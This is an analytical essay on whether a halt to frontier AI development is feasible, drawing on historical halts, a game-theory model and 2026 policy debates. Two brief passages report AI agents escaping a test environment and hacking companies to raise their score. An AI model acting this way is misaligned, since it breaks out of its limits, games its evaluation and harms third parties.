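Germany abandoned an advanced reactor at Kalkar in 1991, six years after engineers had finished it. The cost had risen from a planned 500 million marks to 7 billion, and the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to let the reactor start. The federal government could have overruled the state but did not want to take sole responsibility, especially after Chernobyl. The power companies had also lost interest because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected. The federal government later sold the site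 for €2.5 million to a businessman who turned it into an amusement park. France, meanwhile, had started a much larger reactor of the same type.

Wyhl and Kalkar never produced power, but Germany's other reactors ran for decades and made money for their owners. In 2000 the government and the power companies agreed to phase them out. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, when they supplied about 22 per cent of Germany's electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel closed eight of the 17 reactors immediately and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The companies went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage.

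People once considered Germany's nuclear phase-out irreversible, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026). In March 2026 the far-right party AfD proposed restarting reactors. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). Experts were still calling for a policy change in November, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). So far no German reactor has restarted.

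### Peaceful nuclear explosions and a giant collider

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare, which tried to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Its best-known promoter was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. Planners hoped to blast a new canal across Central America. The commission carried out 27 tests, one of which dug a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. Others released natural gas from underground rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive, and no company wanted to sell it to households.

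Plowshare, the US programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, ended gradually, without a single decision to stop it. The Atomic Energy Commission dropped a plan to blast out a harbour in Alaska in 1962, after Inupiat villagers and several biologists objected. In 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to require a statewide vote before any further nuclear explosion there. Federal funding stopped in 1977, after about $770 million, and no government has revived it. The Soviet Union continued its own programme until 1988 and set off more than 120 peaceful nuclear explosions.

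The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an American particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to around $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug 23 kilometres of tunnel. The Cold War was over, members wanted to reduce the deficit, and the House voted against the collider by nearly two to one.

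Congress saved money by cancelling the Texas collider, but the research continued elsewhere. European physicists at CERN, near Geneva, built the smaller Large Hadron Collider and used it in 2012 to discover the Higgs boson, which the Americans had hoped to find with theirs.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. That year the Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in *Remaking Eden* that people would inevitably use genetic technologies to choose their children's traits, and that the global market would prevail over governments. Dozens of countries responded to Dolly by banning human cloning. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

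Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit, is hard to stop because thousands of laboratories have the necessary tools and a small team can do the work. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. At least 70 countries prohibit heritable editing. In the United States, Congress has barred regulators since 2015 from considering applications to try it.

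This halt has mostly held in the eight years since He's announcement. There were no international inspectors, and no large programme had to be cancelled. Ethical objections and fear for the children's health contributed to the halt. So did weak demand, because parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually do so by choosing among unedited embryos. But the halt may not last. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

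### Which AI markers were present?

| Case | Rivals level or ahead | Paid for itself | Large part of the economy | Widely spread | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Yes | No | Only around Seattle | No | Some Air Force interest |
| Zwentendorf | No race | Never ran | No | No | No |
| German nuclear power | No race | Yes | About a fifth of electricity | 17 reactors, few owners | No |
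| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Yes | No | No | No | Closely related to weapons |
| Super Collider | CERN was planning one | No | No | No | No |
| Cloning and gene-edited children | No open rival | Not tested | No | Yes | No |

A great power can halt a technology even when its rivals have caught up and are continuing. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner when Concorde and the Tu-144 were already flying, and the United States gave up nuclear excavation while the Soviet Union was doing more of it.

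But in these cases a country could achieve most of its aims by stopping alone. Americans avoided the expense of building a supersonic airliner, whatever the French did. A halt on AI is meant to prevent a danger that would cross borders, so a country would need others to stop too. Austria refused to run its own reactor, yet eight years later the fallout from Chernobyl contaminated it more heavily than most of western Europe. These cases are good evidence about whether governments will choose to stop, but not about whether one country's halt on AI would work.

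Germany shut down its nuclear power stations even though they were **self-financing**. The owners could keep their reactors running without outside investment, and they had lawyers and political allies, but they still needed the government's permission. They won compensation, not the right to continue. However, their customers could buy the same electricity from other kinds of power station, while AI companies' customers would have no substitute for the better models that a halt prevented.

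None of the halted technologies had **economic weight** on the scale of AI. The four largest spenders on AI plan to spend as much every four days in 2026 as the American government spent on its entire supersonic airliner program, adjusted for inflation. German nuclear power comes closest, but Germany took 23 years from the first agreement to the last closure, so it had time to find other sources of electricity. A halt on AI might have to take effect within months. Zwentendorf and Kalkar do show that a technology can be halted even after it has been paid for. Both plants were finished, and switching them on would have cost little compared with building them.

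Only gene editing had reached **wide diffusion**. Thousands of people had the tools, but laws and scientists' disapproval kept nearly all of them from making edited children. The only known exception is one scientist, whose work led to the birth of three. That was a serious breach, but it didn't endanger anyone else. A single breach of an AI halt could do far more harm, so an equally effective halt might not be enough.

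These cases never really tested the **military use** marker. Plowshare's explosives came from the same laboratories as nuclear weapons, and the Air Force was interested in large supersonic aircraft, but commanders relied on neither programme. Automated AI research has no precedent here, because none of these technologies could do the research to improve itself. AI also combines foreign rivals, large profits, wide diffusion and military demand, which none of these technologies did.

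### Were these cases chosen because they succeeded?

All these cases ended in a halt, so they are a poor guide to how often attempts to halt a technology succeed. Suppose governments consider stopping 100 technologies that foreign rivals are also pursuing, and stop five. They also consider stopping 20 technologies without rivals, and again stop five. The success rate is 5 per cent with rivals and 25 per cent without them, but a historian who studied only the ten halts would find that half happened despite rivals, and might wrongly conclude that rivals make no difference.

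Kirchhof's book has a similar limitation. It covers five countries that either decided at some point to phase out nuclear power or never adopted it, and leaves out France and Britain, which are investing in new reactors. Even among the five, a decision to stop was not always final. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden chose to phase out nuclear power in the distant future, but it still runs six reactors.

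AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which deliberately looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading. This method suits their aim of learning under what circumstances ethical concerns or risks to other people can overcome large incentives, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

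Several of the cases described here would barely meet AI Impacts' definition. Congress cancelled the Super Collider to save money, and many Austrians and Germans feared being hurt in a nuclear accident. Gene editing fits best, because scientists and clinics have given up possible fame and income mainly for the sake of children who do not exist yet.

The definition may also be stricter than a halt on AI requires. A government that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would stop out of self-interest. Stopping would be harder for a government that doubted the danger, because it would be giving up something valuable over a risk it did not believe in. AI Impacts does include that situation in its question.

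Cases picked because the technology was stopped can still disprove a claim that something never happens. The supersonic airliner, for example, disproves the claim that no government will stop a technology once its rivals have it. These cases cannot settle the weaker claim that rivals make a halt less likely, which may well be true.

### Were they worth having anyway?

Some of these technologies were bad investments, so stopping them took little restraint. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for a supersonic airliner. Plowshare produced gas that nobody wanted, and the Super Collider would never have made a profit. AI, by contrast, already brings in billions of dollars a quarter, and investors expect much more.

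This objection is fair for those three, but not for the German reactors, which were making money when the government closed them. It is only partly fair for Zwentendorf, which could have sold electricity for decades.

People also tend to realize how little a technology was worth only after they give it up. In 1969 Nixon considered the supersonic airliner essential to American leadership in aviation. Congress cancelled it, and American companies kept leading the world for decades with slower jets. Some of the losses governments now expect from stopping AI may also turn out to be illusory, but it would be rash to count on that.

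### Did the halts last?

The American supersonic airliner has stayed cancelled for 55 years and Zwentendorf has stayed shut for 48. The German phase-out is more recent and has strong opponents. How long a halt lasts seems to depend partly on what happens to the equipment. Austrian politicians kept trying to open Zwentendorf while its owners maintained it, and gave up once the owners began to sell the parts. German companies are dismantling their reactors, so a restart becomes more expensive every year.

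A halt on AI under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be easier to reverse than Austria's ban on nuclear power. Companies would keep running their data centres to serve existing models, so a government that changed its mind could start a large training run almost immediately. The halt would therefore need political support for as long as it lasted, whereas Austria's ban became easier to keep once there was no plant to start.

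A halt that was later lifted may still have succeeded if its supporters only wanted a pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The halt only had to last until scientists agreed on precautions, and researchers resumed most of the work the following year under new safety rules.

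### The size of the prize

None of these civilian technologies offered anything like the power that governments may expect from superintelligence. Senator Barry Goldwater, who supported the supersonic airliner, complained that its critics were using the same scare tactics as the scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Those scientists failed to stop the bomb, which promised military supremacy. A committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build it, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, largely because he feared the Soviet Union might build one first.

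Governments have occasionally given up weapons too. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which went undetected by inspectors because the treaty didn't provide for any. The United States could stop without proof that others had stopped because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up the most capable AI might have no equivalent deterrent, so it would have much more reason to insist on checking that its rivals had stopped too.

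## Does saying that a halt is infeasible help to make it so?

A government that expects its rival to carry on with a dangerous technology will usually carry on too, and the rival will then feel justified in doing the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, and the Fudan researchers thought that no state wanted to restrict its own capabilities. If both governments reason like this, neither will propose a halt, and people can later cite the fact that no halt happened as proof that a halt was impossible.

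The American sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, meaning a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a financially sound bank in 1932. A rumour spread that it was about to fail, and depositors rushed to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so the withdrawals made it fail. Each depositor acted sensibly, because anyone who ignored the rumour would have lost money.

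### Which claims can belief make true?

If the bank had already lost its depositors' money, it would have failed without any rumour, and anyone who predicted the failure would have been right. We can tell which kind of claim is being made about a halt by asking whether the halt would work if everyone involved expected it to. Sixteen hidden chips are equally hard to find whatever governments believe, so evidence can settle whether inspectors would miss them. The claim that "China will never agree" is different, because Chinese leaders' willingness to agree depends partly on what they expect from Washington.

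Pessimism can also make a halt harder to enforce. A government that thinks a halt will never happen has little reason to pay for chip registers or train inspectors. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that governments will try a halt and a 50 per cent chance that it will work if they do, so the overall chance of success is 15 per cent. If pessimism cuts the first figure to 10 per cent and neglected preparations cut the second to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 3 per cent. The pessimists would then be right that an attempt would probably fail, partly because their pessimism had discouraged preparation.

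In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes a game that shows when beliefs about a rival matter. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a player who builds it loses 1 unit. If either builds it, there is a chance *p* that it destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. If they survive and only one of them built it, that player takes 10 units from the other. Grace set *p* at 50 per cent and found that each player should then do whatever the other does.

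Grace's payoffs also show how sure a player has to be. If *q* is the chance that the other player will hold back, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > 0.9/*p* − 1.

| Chance that building AI destroys everything | Confidence needed that the other player will hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| Above 90% | None |

Suppose both players put the danger at 50 per cent and are 85 per cent confident in each other. A speech that lowers their confidence to 70 per cent would make both of them build. It would not affect players who put the danger at 20 per cent, because they would build anyway. Players who came to put the danger at 60 per cent would hold back despite the speech.

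Grace made up the numbers for illustration, and in them extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, two players who trusted each other would hold back once the danger exceeded about 8 per cent. In surveys that Grace cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent.

### From a petition to a presidential dismissal

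On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies to get a higher score. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

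The signatories agreed with sceptics that nobody could currently control the pace of frontier AI, but they treated this as a problem to solve. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

By one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signatories included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had also helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

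Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more hopeful in his forecasts that people would handle AI wisely, largely because of the statement. He called his probabilities guesses, but his reaction shows how a self-fulfilling prophecy can fail. An employee who privately wanted to slow down could now see that more than a thousand others were willing to say so.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was "softpedaling" because it barely hinted at extinction. His complaint has some practical importance, because in Grace's game players who see more danger need less confidence in each other. But a blunter statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures, so each employee would have learned less about what the others thought.

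Some politicians responded. President Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI, according to Semafor. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the petition in August. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent incidents a "warning shot".

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him.

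If pessimism about one another had been the companies' main obstacle, these statements should have largely removed it. Yet two days later, the only concrete measure from Anthropic and OpenAI was to admit independent observers, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). The companies still faced antitrust law and Chinese competition, and they had no established way to check one another's training. They also had reason to discount Musk's support, because he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and launched xAI a few months later.

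When reporters asked Trump about the proposals on 13 September, he said "we can put guardrails", but also that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He doubted the danger and wanted to win, but did not argue that a slowdown would fail. This puts him in the top row of the table, where a promise from China would make no difference. House Speaker Mike Johnson said other Republicans worried that regulation would let China win. A credible Chinese promise might reassure them.

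Trump's position has changed several times. In May he backed out of signing an executive order on AI, which Fortune (2026) attributed to pressure from technology billionaires, but in June he signed one. He considered more controls in July, dismissed the warnings in September, and by the end of that month had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says the White House later recommended steps similar to his evaluators. None of this was a halt, but these reversals make confident predictions about what Washington will never do look unwise.

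TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the September proposals a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan gave Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion, because it left agreement with China until the last step and kept American export controls in place.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

The reasons Amodei gave at the end of November for calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" mostly support the claim that it is undesirable. AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely are irrelevant to whether a halt would work. The danger that authoritarian states will build AI first is an objection only to a halt that excludes China.

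Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He evidently thinks his own company can stop, so "infeasible" must refer to getting everyone else to stop too. Saying that a halt is infeasible can help make it so, especially when the speaker heads a leading AI company. A senator who would rather not consider a halt can now cite Amodei. However, the law Amodei proposes would let the government block dangerous training runs, and officials would need a similar power to enforce a halt.

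The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Its members think making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the United States' lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland thinks Amodei believes a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the risks "very small".

The group would start with an American pause and talks with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

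Unlike Amodei's plan, this one would test whether China is willing to stop. But Chinese leaders might draw out the talks while their companies caught up. A failed attempt would also make the next one harder to propose.

The agreement the group has in mind is the "verified slowdown" it proposed in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in view of one another. They would disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo admitted to Axios that the audience would probably not listen, but thought it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good". He was separating what would work from what governments will do, two questions that people who call a halt infeasible often treat as one.

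### Who gains from each claim?

An AI company gains if people think a halt is hopeless. Its executives can say they would gladly stop if everyone else did, and then keep training models. They can even gain from calling for a slowdown they expect never to happen, because they look responsible while giving up little.

Critics made similar accusations in September. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called Amodei's essay "the IPO story in essay form", meaning a way to sell Anthropic's shares. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, said AI companies feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Others suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. Sacks has his own version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. According to Bove (2026), he warned in January that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race.

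Campaigners have an interest too, because donors and volunteers respond to deadlines. A campaign does best if the last chance always seems close but never quite gone. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. Unlike most markers, this one has a date, though people could disagree about what "basically" means. The situation has already changed in one respect since June 2025, because AI agents have hacked companies without instructions to do so.

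People who want to speed up also say that time is running out. Wolajacy's essay argues that now may be the best chance anyone will get to build superintelligence, because a paused industry might never recover. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of worry baffling and compares it to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

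### Did earlier windows close?

Until about 2023, most people who worried about AI thought a global pause was unlikely, according to Alexander (2026) in *Against SURA*. Many became more hopeful when ChatGPT made the public notice AI. In 2022, Grace had described colleagues who hoped to design a perfectly good, godlike AI but thought it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to stop a dangerous one.

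Grace also quoted a prediction by the researcher Steven Byrnes that attempts to slow AI through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like technological progress. He also expected such attempts to turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Regulation has not slowed AI much so far, as he predicted. But sceptics underestimated how far opinion could move, and many AI researchers now ask for help to slow down.

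The 2023 letter asked companies to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and none did. The campaign continued, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Support for a halt broadened, but compliance with one became harder to verify as the number of chips grew and algorithms improved. Judging whether it was becoming too late for a halt required following both trends.

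Forecasts of the deadline have moved as well. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's scenario assumed that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. In November the group headed an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion would begin some time before superintelligence, so the two dates are not directly comparable. Still, the group revises its forecasts too often to tell governments which month will be their last chance to halt AI development.

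### The case for saying that it is too late

Someone who sincerely believes that a halt will fail has a good reason to say so, because other people can then put their effort into something else. Suppose that a halt would remove a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a campaign would raise the chance of a halt by two percentage points, which lowers the risk by 0.4 points. The same money, spent on making AI safer, would lower the risk by 0.5 points if no halt happens. If there is a 90 per cent chance of no halt, the safety work lowers the risk by 0.45 points on average and is the better choice, but if that chance is 60 per cent, the figure falls to 0.3 points and the campaign is better. People who hide their doubts about a halt may therefore lead donors to make the wrong choice.

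Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, makes a careful version of this case. He wants people to keep working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he also wants a backup, Plan C, in case the race continues. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about safety would stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would use the time to study AI on the brink of superintelligence and release a safer system just before a careless competitor caught up. Alexander thinks some activists would ruin this backup for almost no benefit by urging careful companies to stop and their staff to resign, whatever everyone else does.

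Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C means racing in practice, because careful companies have to speed up to gain the lead they mean to use for safety. If every company considers itself the careful one, their backup plans for a race make that race more likely.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that a company could stop alone and keep the option to resume. It would announce that it had stopped research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. Irving admits that this condition would be awkward to apply, because the evidence about what competitors were doing would be ambiguous and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.

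Conditional promises work somewhat like deposit insurance, which discourages bank runs. Merton noted that bank failures became far rarer after the US government began insuring deposits in the 1930s. Depositors no longer had to guess what others would do, because they would get their money back either way. Similarly, a company that stops first loses less if it can resume when nobody follows, although nobody would compensate it for the lost time.

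The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, but he does not oppose preparing to slow AI down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he expects governments to try to control the pace of AI sooner or later, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. Even a sceptic can therefore help by explaining what is missing. Saying that a halt is infeasible until inspectors can check Chinese data centres gives engineers and diplomats a problem to work on, whereas simply calling it infeasible discourages them from trying.

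### Does the public want AI to slow down?

American polls suggest that voters would support stopping AI, although people who say that nobody will ever stop it often assume the opposite. In 2023 a survey for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72 per cent of Americans wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 polling, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the status quo. Gallup found the same year that 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

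Two of these surveys came from groups that campaign for restrictions, and none asked whether people would accept a recession or risk falling behind China. People also have different worries about AI. Fortune reported in May 2026 that most Americans, including most Republicans, feared its effects on jobs, and that their other concerns included education and children's mental health. A government could address many of these concerns by regulating how employers and schools use existing models.

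There is clearly public support for slowing AI in the United States, but the president and Congress have not yet acted on it. Voters who want AI to slow down may still choose candidates for other reasons. The data centre moratoriums that passed in November suggest that some will vote on the issue when it is on the ballot, though they may also have been thinking about noise or electricity bills.

Politicians and experts may also misjudge the public. Grace reports no trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, several of whom were already worried, and complains that colleagues treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that would be dangerous to wake. A member of Congress who wrongly thinks voters want AI developed at full speed could learn from the polls, much as AI employees learned from the petition. Chinese leaders do not have to win competitive elections, so American opinion matters to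 them mainly as a sign of whether Washington would keep its side of a deal.
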